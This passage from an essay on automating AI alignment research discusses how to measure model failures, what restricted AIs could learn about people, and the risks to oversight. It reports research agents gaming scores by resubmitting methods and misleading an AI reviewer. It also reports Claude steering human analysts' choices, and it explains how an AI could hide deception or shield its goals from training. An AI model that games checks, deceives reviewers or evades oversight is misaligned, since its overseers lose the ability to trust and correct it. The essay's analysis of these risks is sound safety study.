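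| Failure | What a scorer has to find out | Knowledge of people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing uncertainty | Does the model's confidence match how often it is right? | Almost none |
| Prompt injection | Did the model obey an instruction hidden in its data? | Little, if the instruction asks for something a program can recognise |
| Hallucination | Does the source support the claim? | Mostly knowledge of language |
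| Deception | Does the model state something it privately knows to be false? | Some, to write situations that tempt it to lie |
| Power seeking | Did the model take power or cause harm without needing to? | Some, to label the actions |
| Sycophancy, jailbreaks, social bias, privacy, reward hacking | Is the answer honest, harmful, prejudiced or intrusive, or contrary to what the user wanted? | A lot |

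The researchers needed this knowledge before the agents started. For each benchmark, they inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand. They also found that improving the score on a single benchmark did not produce a fix that generalised, so someone had to choose several that measured the same failure in different ways. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, notes that designing measures is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research. He groups it with conceptual work, because one can imagine automating the experiments without automating the design of measures.

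An AI without human models could have done a surprising amount of the rest. One technique in the agents' literature survey uses pairs of prompts that ask the same question with and without pressure from the user. The training changes the model until its answer under pressure is close to the answer that a frozen copy gives without pressure. In symbols, it minimises

KL(*p*(answer | pressure) ‖ *q*(answer | no pressure)),

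where *p* is the model in training, *q* is the frozen copy and KL measures the difference between two probability distributions. An AI could write and improve this program while treating the prompts as meaningless lists of numbers, if people supplied the pairs. About 74% of the agents' methods used text that the target model had generated itself, and a restricted AI could run such methods without ever reading the text. In one experiment, the choice of training objective also mattered more than the choice of data, which is encouraging because the objective is the mathematical part.

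The scores would reveal little about people. If each of 150 attempts returned four scores, rounded to the nearest percent, the AI would receive at most about 4,000 bits. The smallest target models have 2 billion parameters, or 32 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. Enough of this information is about people that the developers would have to stop the AI from reading the parameters or the target model's answers.

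The AI would also lose much of the published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals built on one published approach. In single runs, removing the literature survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Developers could give a restricted AI the equations without the explanations, but a paper on sycophancy is about why a system flatters its users. The AI would have to rediscover some ideas by trial and error, but the study suggests it could still make progress.

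Hubinger's claim is therefore too strong for this kind of research. But a restricted AI that did this research would write the programs that train unrestricted models, which is the loophole he warned about.

### Errors that reviewers do not notice

People still have to decide what they can conclude about the next AI system from successful experiments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research could lead developers to release a dangerous system even if none of the research agents is trying to sabotage the work. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, since experts can agree on whether the proof is correct. Deciding whether the results of an honesty test apply to a much more capable AI is what the paper calls a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, in which human judgement is systematically flawed. Other sciences correct such mistakes through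 later experiments, but developers who wrongly conclude that an AI is safe may not get the chance to do so.

Developers can also combine correct results incorrectly. Suppose they begin with even odds that a new AI is secretly working against them, and each of ten papers halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one shared assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper, it falls to 33%. Agents that are copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions. In case studies of other automated alignment runs, independent repeats tended to converge on the same strategies and fail in the same ways, which supports this concern.

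Leaving out human models would solve only part of this problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval concentrates an AI's errors among those that reviewers miss. An AI never trained on approval would not have this bias, but it would be more likely to make mistakes that no human would make and to produce arguments that humans can't follow. This hardly matters for proofs, because a program can check them. But an unfamiliar argument about whether a test is relevant may be no better than a persuasive one.

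### Danger and oversight

Some researchers think alignment is among the most dangerous subjects to give an AI. Much of it involves writing AI code or modelling human psychology, both of which Yudkowsky ranked as more dangerous than engineering nanosystems. An AI that knows how training changes a model's goals may be able to protect its own goals from training. If it knows how researchers detect deception, it knows what to hide, and if it helps to train its successor, it can pass its goals on.

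In the August study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. One agent that wanted to imitate a benchmark wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. The reviewer was another AI, but this is a mild example of the tailoring to a reviewer that Kumar and Garrabrant feared. None of the attempts to mislead the reviewer produced a method that reached the top three.

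Shah, by contrast, thinks that supervising an AI's reasoning can stop it from manipulating people, even though it learns something about them in the process. Supervisors could look for signs of deception inside the network, train the AI on situations designed to make it misbehave, and examine what it would have done in different circumstances. In 2021, he guessed that a plan of this kind was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one without human models. He conceded that supervising the reasoning as well as the results might introduce risks that are unnecessary for some tasks.

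The monitoring in the August study gives Shah's view some support. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitoring caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal in its reasoning that it plans to cheat, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Human supervisors may be easier to influence than they realise. *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* (The Insider, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude on a statistical study. They made four choices between two reasonable options, and a coin toss secretly decided which option Claude would favour. The analysts picked Claude's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. When explaining their decisions, 77% repeated Claude's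 arguments, but only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from. The researchers had deliberately strengthened Claude's preferences but forbidden it to mislead anyone, so the influence didn't depend on lies. Analysts who worked with Claude were also faster and made fewer serious errors.

The experiment doesn't refute Shah, because these analysts were not inspecting an AI for signs of betrayal. But alignment researchers make many similar choices between reasonable options, such as which measure of honesty to trust, and an AI that understood them could influence a whole research programme this way. An AI without human models would be much worse at exerting such influence, but it would also be of little help with those choices, so people would have to make them alone or ask a language model.
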